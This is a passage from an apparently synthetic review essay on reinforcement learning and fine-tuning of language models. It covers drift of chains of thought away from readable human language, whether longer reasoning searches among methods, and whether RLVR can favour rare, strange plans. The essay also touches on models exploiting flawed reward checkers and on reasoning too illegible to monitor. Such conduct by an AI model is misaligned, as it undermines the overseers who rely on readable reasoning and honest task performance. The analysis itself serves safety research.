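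Supervised fine-tuning is different because the reasoning is part of the target. Training heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out something in the examples. The proof assumes that every possible text has some probability both in human writing and in the distribution behind the examples, so the model can't rule out anything entirely. The resulting limit is finite but could be enormous, because it depends on the largest mismatch between those two distributions across all possible texts. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

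The theorem about reward, which sounds the most worrying, does not show that developers must choose between capable models and readable ones. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift it describes can come from the answers while the reasoning text stays the same. A perfect model, meaning one with the highest possible reward, never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so by this definition the perfect model has infinite drift. Any model within a finite cap on drift therefore has less than the highest reward, and blending in a little of the perfect model raises both its reward and its drift.

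This might take very little drift. Suppose people get a sum right 99% of the time and make the same slip the other 1%. Suppose also that a model reasons as people do, both when it gets the sum right and when it slips, but slips less often. With a drift of only 0.08, it can cut its error rate to one in a million, and with 0.15, to one in a billion. More drift would still allow a higher reward, but the gain would be too small to notice.

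Harder problems require more drift. If people solve a problem only 1% of the time and a model solves it 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 6.8. Sullivan and Koller argue that a model which kept the usual human reasoning on such a problem would have to give correct answers after mistaken reasoning, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could write the argument that the successful 1% of people give. It would then have drifted far by this definition while using a human method in plain language, as the premise about reweighting predicts.

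The theorems do not show how much drift training needs in practice. Sullivan and Koller say this probably depends on the task, and very little may be enough for some tasks. They did not test the theorem about reward, but they suggest it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward hurt performance. In DeepSeek's comparison, the model with the language reward did about as well in mathematics as the model without it, and slightly worse in coding.

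### How much models drift in practice

Sullivan and Koller studied when drift happens, which is a more useful question. They expected it on tasks a base model cannot already do, because training then has to find new behaviour and may change the model's language in the process. They trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in all.

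Nobody can calculate the full distribution of human language, so Sullivan and Koller measured how easily other models could follow a model's reasoning. Three small chat models read the first part of a solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed its final answer. If the chat models guessed better from one model's partial solutions than from another's, Sullivan and Koller took the first model to have drifted less from human language.

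Before RLVR, Qwen already reached the right answer about 61% of the time, but it often went on to invent further questions, which lowered its score. About two-thirds of its gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had much more of the task to learn.

| Model | Correct before training, counting first answers | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility of RLVR reasoning relative to fine-tuning |
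|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column adds up the difference in readers' success as they saw more of each solution. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma less legible than fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The pattern held when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy alone don't explain it.

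They also had copies of the same model from other training runs read each model's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained with RLVR understood one another less well than copies trained by fine-tuning did, which suggests that each run's reasoning drifted in its own direction. If larger models behave the same way, a developer could not rely on one model to interpret the reasoning of another with the same training.

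The results fit the hypothesis, but the test is small. Only Qwen could already do the task, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two models might explain why it did not drift. The fine-tuned models learned from the dataset's own short worked solutions, which may be easier to follow. School arithmetic was new to these models only in that they were bad at it. Llama's improvement from 8% to 23% could mean that it found new methods or that it used ones it already had more reliably.

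The examples of drift are also mild. One problem asks for the price of grooming a dog if the groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30 and correctly answered $70. It had confused the dog with the grooming, but it used the same method a schoolchild would. Larger models also put ordinary thoughts in peculiar wording. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

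More extreme drift does occur. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, revealed in an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which "Ear illusions" is a complete line. They also summarise Jose (2025), who removed the nonsensical passages from the reasoning of models such as R1 and found that the models did considerably worse. The passages evidently helped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chain of thought only imitates human explanations. But the maze experiments are a reason not to assume that such passages contain hidden ideas. They could be shorthand for ordinary steps, or help in some way that has little to do with what the words mean.

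## Whether longer reasoning refines one method or searches many

A model that keeps writing can refine one approach, by checking it, repairing mistakes and rewording it, or it can search, by trying approaches that differ in method. Suppose it is proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Writing out an induction and then checking the algebra three times is refinement, while abandoning induction to build a square from L-shaped strips of 1, 3, 5 and more dots is search. According to the premise about refinement, extra thinking goes mostly into checking and repair.

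The length of a chain of thought does not show how many different methods the model tried. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of picking a particular method each time it starts afresh. In 100 independent starts, its chance of picking that method at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If nine in ten of those starts instead return to an approach the model has already tried, only ten are independent, and the chance falls to about 10%. Both chains could be equally long and use phrases like "let me try another way" equally often.

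### What fills a long chain of thought

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided 400 of R1's chains of thought into stages. R1 first restates the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer, which the team calls the bloom cycle. Any number of reconstruction cycles follow, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before R1 settles on a final answer. GPT-4o marked where each stage began and ended, guided by the team's hand-annotated examples, and the team inspected the results. The chains came from four kinds of task, including mathematics and deliberately confusing sentences. The opening restatement stayed about the same length across all four, as did the final stage, and the chains differed in length mainly because of the reconstruction cycles.

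In the longer reconstruction cycles, R1 usually takes up a new approach and follows it to an answer. In the shorter ones, it either starts on a new idea and drops it, or goes back over something it has already considered, which the team calls "rumination". In one problem, R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It treated the three as a single block and got 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240. In its 13th cycle it returned to 240, in the 18th it started on a formula but gave up, and in the 20th it worked through another version of fixing a seat and got 480.

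New approaches were more common early in a chain. They resurfaced later in long cycles, which made up roughly one cycle in five, though this varied a lot between problems. Most of R1's later restarts therefore resemble the nine in ten that don't count.

The team measured how often R1 ruminated by calculating the share of five-word sequences in a chain that were repeats. On harder mathematics problems, this share rose and the vocabulary became less varied, so R1 repeated itself most where a new method might have helped most. The measure is crude because a model that tries a new method on the same problem will reuse many of the same phrases.

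Other work also suggests that a good part of the extra length is checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a long input made models reason more briefly. The text before the first candidate answer shrank by only 12%, but the text after it shrank by 36%, and the models were less likely to start another self-check. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies about 19% of reasoning steps as evaluation, compared with 5% in the models' final answers. The largest category, at 34%, was applying a procedure, which is neither refinement nor search.

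R1 dates from January 2025, and its habits may come partly from the worked examples DeepSeek chose rather than from reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues examined two later models and found that Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but OpenAI's gpt-oss followed a very different pattern.

### Changes of strategy midway

DeepSeek drew attention to "aha moments", in which R1-Zero interrupted itself and reconsidered. If such moments often led to a new and better method, the model would be searching among methods within a single chain of thought. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this on more than a million chains of thought. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars to free one that is blocked. They saved versions of each model during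 training and tested every version on the same problems.

To find changes of strategy, the researchers first filtered for cues such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had switched strategies or only hesitated. If there was no cue or GPT-4o's judgement was uncertain, the researchers recorded no change. GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

Only 6.3% of the chains contained a change of strategy, and the changes did not become more common or more useful as training went on. For the smallest Qwen model, attempts with a change were right 2.6% of the time and attempts without one 16.4% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the harm because more than four-fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. In mathematics alone, attempts were right 14% of the time with a change and 33%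 without, and the gap narrowed to about 8 percentage points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. In crosswords, attempts with a change did better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Even the gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. A model probably switches when its first approach is going badly, and those attempts would often have failed anyway. The same doubt applies to *Know When to Stop* (2026), which reports that announcements of a new approach were more than four times as common in incorrect chains as in correct ones. The rarity of the changes matters more for the premise, but it is also uncertain, because a model can change its method without writing "wait". d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give inconsistent rates for R1, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

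They also prompted the change themselves by telling the model, after it had answered, that it needed to reconsider and having it answer again. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%, with about twice as many answers going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The models could evidently do better on a second look, but they seldom took a helpful one on their own. The gain is not evidence of search, though, because correcting an arithmetic error would raise the score just as finding a new method would.

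### Persisting with a known method

Psychologists call the habit of sticking with a method that has worked before, when a better one is available, a "mental set". *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in three models that predate today's reasoning models: two versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The study used 12 small sums. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3, but in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel and the solver only has to add 5 and 9.

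When prompted to reason step by step, all three models took three steps on the sums they got right, including those with the shortcut. Without that prompt, they took one step on the sums they got right, but they got fewer right. Haq and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning induces a mental set.

The experiment gives little support for this. A mental set comes from earlier success, so a model with one should miss the shortcut more often after seeing long sums first, but the order made no difference to the number of steps. These models may have used three steps each time because that is how they lay out arithmetic. At most, the result shows that a model asked to show its working may use a standard method when a shorter one exists.

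### Search within the text

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case, under the name Meta Chain-of-Thought. It starts from the observation that textbooks in the training text print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts that came before them. Its example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points, changing pivot whenever it touches a new one. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but reading it doesn't teach someone how to find it. Only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it, because the standard methods don't work on the problem.

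Xiang and colleagues argue that a model could learn the missing exploration and write it out in its chain of thought. If it can abandon an unpromising attempt and continue from any earlier step, it can carry out any tree search, a procedure that explores branching options and gives up on the poor ones. The team compared how several models reasoned about one mathematics problem. OpenAI's o1 kept returning to earlier points and repeating itself, much like the written record of a tree search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved the problem and then solved it again from the beginning. The team suspected that o1's developers had trained it on examples of search, but one problem is weak evidence for that.

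Backtracking is a form of search, but not always a search among methods. In Countdown, a player who has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 might write 25 + 30 = 55, see that this is too large, go back and try 30 − 25. A player who does this 50 times has searched many combinations by one method, trial and error. This is consistent with the premise that longer reasoning refines one method, which rules out only that models try many different methods.

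Xiang and colleagues were cautious about this. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Gandhi and others trained a model on records of searches for solutions to Countdown puzzles. The model solved about 1% of the puzzles that had defeated every hand-written search program, and up to 4% after further training on its own successes. Xiang and colleagues concluded that writing search into the text clearly makes the search more efficient, but that there was "only weak evidence" of models discovering new methods of reasoning. They wrote this at the start of 2025, so it describes the first reasoning models, not current ones.

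### Newer models

Companies now hide the full reasoning of their best models, so outsiders need workarounds. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, switched off the models' built-in reasoning and gave them a tool that did nothing except accept text. They forced each model to call the tool before answering, and the models wrote their working into it. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off, so they set it to the lowest level.

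They then turned each solution into a tree. The tree's depth is the number of stages the solution went through, and its width is the largest number of separate passages at any one stage. A model that returns to an earlier stage adds another passage there, which may widen the tree. The table gives the results on 80 competition mathematics problems, with tree measurements shown as medians.

| Model | Correct | Width | Depth | Passages in total |
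|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

The more accurate models branched less. On these problems, at least, the best model followed one path fairly directly in its written reasoning.

This fits the premise, with some reservations. Astra solved nearly all of the problems, and a model that has found a workable method doesn't need to try others, so it might branch far more on problems that are hard for it. Its written reasoning also omits routine steps and may also omit alternatives it considered. Luo and colleagues warn that the text they extracted may not be the models' real reasoning, although in open models, where they could compare the two, the wording and the mix of steps were similar.

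Models follow one path by default, but they can also try several when asked. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked four models to solve each of 80 competition problems in several distinct ways within one response. For comparison, they sorted the solutions people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. Together, the models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 that were not in the human collection, mostly in combinatorics and probability.

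Yang and colleagues stress that each model found fewer strategies than people had, but the human total combines the work of a whole community, and each model had one try. When they ran 20 of the problems twice more, the models' combined total rose from 144 strategies to 167 and then to 177. A model told to vary its method can evidently do so to some extent. The 50 additional strategies may still be familiar ones, since a website doesn't contain everything people know.

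### Many attempts in parallel

The evidence so far concerns a single chain of reasoning, but developers can also run many chains on the same problem and choose among the results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking one model to answer repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. In tests on models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, independent attempts did better in both mathematics and programming for the same number of answers.

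The researchers tested three explanations for the gap. Independent attempts might have benefited from how their answers were combined, by majority vote in mathematics and by automatic tests in programming, but the gap remained when successive answers were combined in the same way. The longer input might have confused the model, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did no harm. The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. With its earlier answers in view, a model thought for less time and produced more similar solutions, sometimes copying the last one almost word for word. On one problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3 answered 147 in its seventh attempt and again in its eighth, with the same argument.

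Good feedback can break this habit. When the researchers showed the models every test their programs had failed, successive attempts matched independent ones for two of the three models. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small Qwen model solved more problems by retrying after being told its first attempt had failed than by making the same total number of independent attempts, except when that number was small. However, both experiments measured only how many problems were solved, and a retry may succeed by fixing a mistake in the old method without trying a new one.

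Separate chains avoid the problem more simply, because none of them has the others' attempts in its context. In the example of the method with a 1% chance, 100 restarts within one chain might be equivalent to only ten independent attempts. Running 100 separate chains makes all the attempts independent, which brings the chance of finding the method back up to 63%.

Separate chains still tend to take the same approach, since they all start from the same probabilities. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted two solutions as different only if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different point of view, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. A language model sorted the solutions and agreed with human judges 85% of the time. On problems chosen to have at least three workable approaches, 16 correct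 solutions from a small base model contained only 2.3 approaches on average, and 1.8 after GRPO. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports similar figures for another small model, with 1.9 strategies in 32 correct solutions before reinforcement learning and 1.7 after GRPO. A training method designed to encourage exploration raised this to 2.4.

*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) includes an extreme case. The task was to make 24 from 2, 2, 4 and 6, which has five kinds of solution, such as (4 + 2) × (6 − 2). All 16 answers were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2, even though they were generated with a procedure meant to produce variety.

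Small samples like these show which methods are common but can easily miss rare ones. If a model had a 5% chance of using some other method on each attempt, there would be a 44% chance that it never used that method in 16 attempts. A rare method can still be useful if it appears only once among thousands of chains, as long as something picks it out.

Whether an unusual method's answer is chosen depends on how the developer selects among the results. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so an answer that only one odd method reaches will lose. If a checker scores every attempt and the developer keeps the best, the number of chains that reached the same answer doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of selection worked better when the attempts covered more approaches, even though individual attempts were no better on average. It would also pick a plan like flooding the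 workshop if that plan scored highest.

The premise that longer reasoning refines one method therefore fairly describes a single chain, in which the model usually picks a method early, perhaps considers a few alternatives, and then does a lot of checking. It is much less reassuring about a system that runs thousands of chains and keeps the highest-scoring one. In such a system, the only remaining obstacle to a strange plan is the low probability that the model writes it even once, and reinforcement learning changes that probability.

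## What reinforcement learning can do to a starting distribution

The reweighting premise is that reinforcement learning can make a strange plan more likely only by shifting probability among methods the model already has. This is mathematically true for one idealised kind of training, but the methods developers actually use differ from it in important ways.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single problem, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing attempt y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

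Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise the total, so R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every attempt. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution does as well.

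Training multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. If a familiar method starts out 1,000 times as likely as an unfamiliar one, training multiplies that ratio by exp((familiar reward − unfamiliar reward)/β).

| Familiar method's reward | Unfamiliar method's reward | β | Odds after training, familiar to unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 607 to 1 |
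| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | about 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | about 1 to 22 |

When two methods earn the same reward, the prior determines which one is favored, but an unfamiliar method can overcome the prior by earning enough extra reward. If the odds against it are 1,000 to 1, it needs an advantage of β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. Because the required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the odds, the prior is easy to overcome when β is small. With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, an advantage of 0.007 would overcome odds of 1,000 to 1, and 0.021 would overcome odds of a billion to one. R1-Zero's penalty was even weaker than these figures imply because DeepSeek kept updating the reference model.

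The example assumes that every attempt by the familiar method earns 0.5, as a program might for passing half its tests. The result changes if the reward is 1 or 0 and the familiar method succeeds half the time. With a small β, the optimum then excludes the failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in their old proportions, so the odds fall only to about 500 to 1. To reach that optimum, the model must learn which of the familiar method's attempts will fail. If it can't, it can improve only by changing methods, and the table applies again, with each method's average reward in place of its score.

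### Training with a weak penalty or none

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL term as part of most practical methods, but the Olmo and K2 teams both left it out. Letting β, the term's weight, shrink towards zero might seem to show the effect of leaving it out. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum then approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, in which the starting model's wrong attempts are removed and its correct attempts keep their odds relative to one another.

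*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to describe training without a penalty, and concludes that such training stays anchored to the base model. But training with no penalty is different from training with a tiny one. Dymetman points out that without the penalty, every distribution that produces only correct attempts gets the same top score. A distribution that always produces the same bizarre but correct solution scores as high as one that keeps the base model's full variety.

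A tiny penalty may not preserve the old odds in practice either, because a real network probably can't represent the filtered model exactly and has to approximate it. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate nearly matches the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output and is wrong 2% of the time. If β is small enough, the second scores higher, even though it has lost most of the variety.

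Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied this narrowing at the level of methods. They count two attempts as the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and reinforcing other attempts affects both similarly. In a test on competition mathematics, the resulting groups largely matched the solution methods a person would recognise. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of attempts, GRPO and two related algorithms are very likely to concentrate on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. In the example above, lowering β to 0.02 would favour the unfamiliar method by about 70 million to 1.

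These results support only part of the premise about reweighting. The model ends up with fewer methods, as the premise implies. But under the theorem about the penalty, the strategy with the highest reward wins, however unlikely it was at the start. Whether a familiar method wins in practice depends heavily on which methods the model tries during training.

### The discovery problem

The formula for the optimum assumes that the reward of every possible attempt is known, but the model learns only from attempts it has written. If a method turns up once in 100,000 attempts, it appears in about one in 6,250 GRPO groups of 16 attempts. If it is the only method that works on a problem, nearly all the groups for that problem contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

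Over a run as long as R1-Zero's, the method would still appear about 53 times if it could be used on every problem. If it could be used on only one problem in 100, it would have about a 41% chance of appearing at all.

How strongly training then reinforces the method depends on how many other attempts in the group succeed. A lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight other attempts also succeed by a familiar method, the advantage falls to about 0.9, and if all 15 others succeed, it is zero. RLVR therefore reinforces an unfamiliar method most strongly on problems where familiar methods fail, and does little to reinforce it on problems they already solve.

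Developers can make discovery easier by showing the model useful methods before reinforcement learning begins. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this as a main purpose of the middle stage of training, which raises the success rate until the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Millidge thinks language models have so far needed little exploration because pretraining already gives them such a wide range of behaviour.

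Huang and colleagues addressed the problem during reinforcement learning. They had another language model list several solution methods for each training problem, then collected a separate group of attempts for each method. Combined with a term that kept any one method from dominating, this raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over the strongest alternatives they tested. Training can then test methods that the model would almost never try on its own, but only if the other model lists them, and that model also learned from human text.

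### What the support theorem rules out

Wu and colleagues prove that standard RLVR can't add to a model's support, the set of correct outputs to which the model assigns a probability above zero. The model never samples an output of probability zero, so it never gets a reward for one.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so every possible text is in the support of every model. Wu and colleagues recognise this and define an effective support as the set of correct outputs whose probability exceeds a small cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000. Training expands this set when it raises a correct output's probability above the cutoff, and shrinks it when it lowers one below.

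A second theorem is meant to show that outputs below the cutoff stay negligible, but its limit is too loose for that. Even if the model has moved from its starting point by a KL divergence of only 0.01, and training adds no deliberate exploration, the limit on the probability of a single such output is at least 14%. The limit also grows with exp(1/β), and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 100%, so it excludes nothing.

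The cutoff is also hard to apply to long chains of thought. If a model gives each token in a 5,000-token solution a 90% chance, the exact text has a probability of about 1 in 10²²⁹, so no long solution would be in the effective support. The cutoff is useful only if it applies to a group of texts, such as all the ways of writing out one method.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model solved a problem at least once in thousands of attempts. They mainly compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning. The starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model. On two mathematics collections, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 3 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed 48 that the starting model had solved. On two collections of factual and scientific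 questions, with 2,048 attempts per question, it gained 13 and lost 48.

Wu and colleagues revise some of these counts in fuller tables that cover more models. The totals below combine mathematics and other subjects.

| Model after training | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
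| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

In every row, the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained through training, though the two largest models lost only about 1% of the problems they could solve before. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in any particular set of 8,192. But chance alone would probably not produce more losses than gains in all five comparisons.

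The counts are only indirect evidence about methods. If a model replaced an ordinary solution with a very strange one, the problem would count as solved both before and after. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability, so a solution that began with a very unlikely token could never appear, however many attempts the researchers made. And no success in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, and a training run could easily find solutions that occur that often.

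One puzzle required the model to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. On a version with 20 points, the starting model solved essentially none on its first attempt and 90% within 4,096 attempts. After training, the model solved 88% on its first attempt. Training reweighted answers the model could already produce, but by enough to make a rare success the normal result. On another task, called Boxnet, a gap remained even when the models had 16,384 attempts, with 34.5% solved before training and 49.2% after. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do, or simply to write answers in the required format.

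Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the solutions to the three mathematics problems that only the trained model had solved. The average was about 66% per token, compared with 76% for the trained model. They conclude that these solutions came from rare parts of the starting distribution. That is plausible, but a high probability per token mostly shows that the wording and steps are familiar, not that the method is.

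### Early narrowing and later widening

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the length of training explains why some researchers find narrowing and others find new abilities. They analyse a single choice among several options. Each option v has a score z(v), which softmax converts into its probability π(v). With learning rate η, the expected change in the score from one update is

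Δz(v) = η × π(v) × (A(v) − Ā),

where A(v) is the option's advantage and Ā is the average advantage, weighted by probability.

The factor π(v) makes the scores of rare methods change slowly. Suppose a model uses a familiar method in 50% of attempts and an unfamiliar one in 0.05%, and the remaining attempts fail. If both methods always succeed, the familiar one's score rises 1,000 times as fast, so the ratio of their probabilities grows beyond the original 1,000 to 1. Training without a penalty can therefore favour the familiar method more than the KL-penalised optimum does. Even if the reward is 0.5 for the familiar method and 1 for the unfamiliar one, the familiar one's score at first rises more than 300 times as fast.

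This is the first stage in the account by Yao and colleagues. The second begins once the familiar method has replaced most of the failures. The average reward is then close to 0.5, so the familiar method has almost no advantage over the average. The unfamiliar method scores above average whenever it appears, so training shifts probability towards it, slowly while it is rare and faster as it becomes more common. In their simulation with three options, an early favourite likewise rose and then lost ground to a better option.

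The second stage depends on the unfamiliar method earning more reward than the familiar one. If the familiar method always earns full reward, every advantage in the group is zero and training doesn't replace it. In RLVR, correct attempts usually earn the same reward, so the familiar method has to keep failing on some problems. Yao and colleagues justify the unequal rewards in their simulation by a correction factor in the algorithm that is unrelated to which method is better. The unfamiliar method also has to appear in the samples, so the discovery problem remains.

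Their experiments with language models support the first stage better than the second. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems. Under ordinary GRPO, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell sharply. In a variant that learned only from attempts scoring below the group's average, entropy fell and later rose above its starting level. Lowering the probability of a bad option raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have, so it need not favour one successful attempt. With 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the variant solved 20, while the base model and ordinary GRPO each solved 14. These results show that a different training rule can preserve or widen a model's range, but not that longer ordinary training does so.

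Later widening is possible in theory, but longer training doesn't guarantee it. The ProRL model was trained for unusually long and still lost the ability to solve more problems than it learned to solve. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy eventually collapsed under several standard recipes, including GSPO, an algorithm under which Yao and colleagues saw entropy recover. Higher entropy also doesn't necessarily mean more methods. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL made the model less certain on average about each token, while its final answers became less varied.

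### How much information each stage supplies

Byrnes also supports the premise about reweighting with his estimate that pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than one bit per million tokens on a very long task marked only as passed or failed. That is roughly a millionth of what pretraining could supply with the same amount of computation. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either stage. Byrnes uses estimates of this kind to suggest that RLVR might contribute only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training compute.

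A pass-or-fail verdict carries a full bit of information only if success and failure are equally likely. The average verdict carries about 0.011 bits if a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and about 0.0002 bits if it succeeds once in 100,000. Reinforcement learning is therefore slowest on problems the model rarely solves, where discovering something new matters most.

Byrnes also compares the two stages in "bits of selection", where each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit. In his hypothetical example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from almost nothing to 0.1%. He counts this as 322 bits, which implies a starting chance of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90%, a 900-fold increase, or about 10 bits.

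One reader asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their computing power on reinforcement learning if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that it makes a small change that companies value highly. They could get the same change with less computing power by imitating a model that already had it, but that doesn't help a company whose model is already the best.

Millidge argues that a few bits can matter so much because most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task, while the reward depends only on the task. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well, even though that supplies a signal at every token. According to Millidge, the useful part of the fine-tuning signal gets lost among details that don't affect success.

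This is a good objection to treating bits as a measure of importance, but it leaves much of Byrnes's case unanswered. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning can succeed only at tasks a few bits away from what the model can already do, and that it could not teach a language from nothing. The explanation is also less reassuring about safety, because Millidge sets aside faulty rewards for the sake of argument. If a checker has a flaw, the same concentrated signal will train the model to exploit it.

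Byrnes suggested that a small share of the information would mean a similarly small share of the change to the model's parameters, unless the learning rates were very different. A reader objected that when an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as if the attempt were pretraining text. One bit of outside information can therefore cause thousands of small adjustments. The reader later added that they might have misread Byrnes's comparison, and that a model has less to learn from its own writing because it already tends to write that way. The objection undermines the inference from few bits to a small change in the parameters, but it doesn't show that the content of the attempt came from outside the model's existing distribution.

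For strange plans, the more serious problem is the starting point of Byrnes's count. Most of his 322 bits would go towards things that a familiar plan and a bizarre one in plain English both need, such as grammatical sentences and basic facts about the world. The distance that matters for safety is from the base model to the bizarre plan, and it can be a small number of bits. Making a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance nearly certain takes about 17 bits of selection. R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million verdicts, so a shortage of information would not have prevented this. The plan would still have had to appear in the samples and receive more reward than the familiar alternatives.

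## Evidence that reinforcement learning selects among methods the model already had

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses methods it already had, the model should solve the same problems before training as after it, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction in April 2025 and largely confirmed it, which set off a debate about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models anything new.

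### More attempts for the base model

They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at every mathematics problem.

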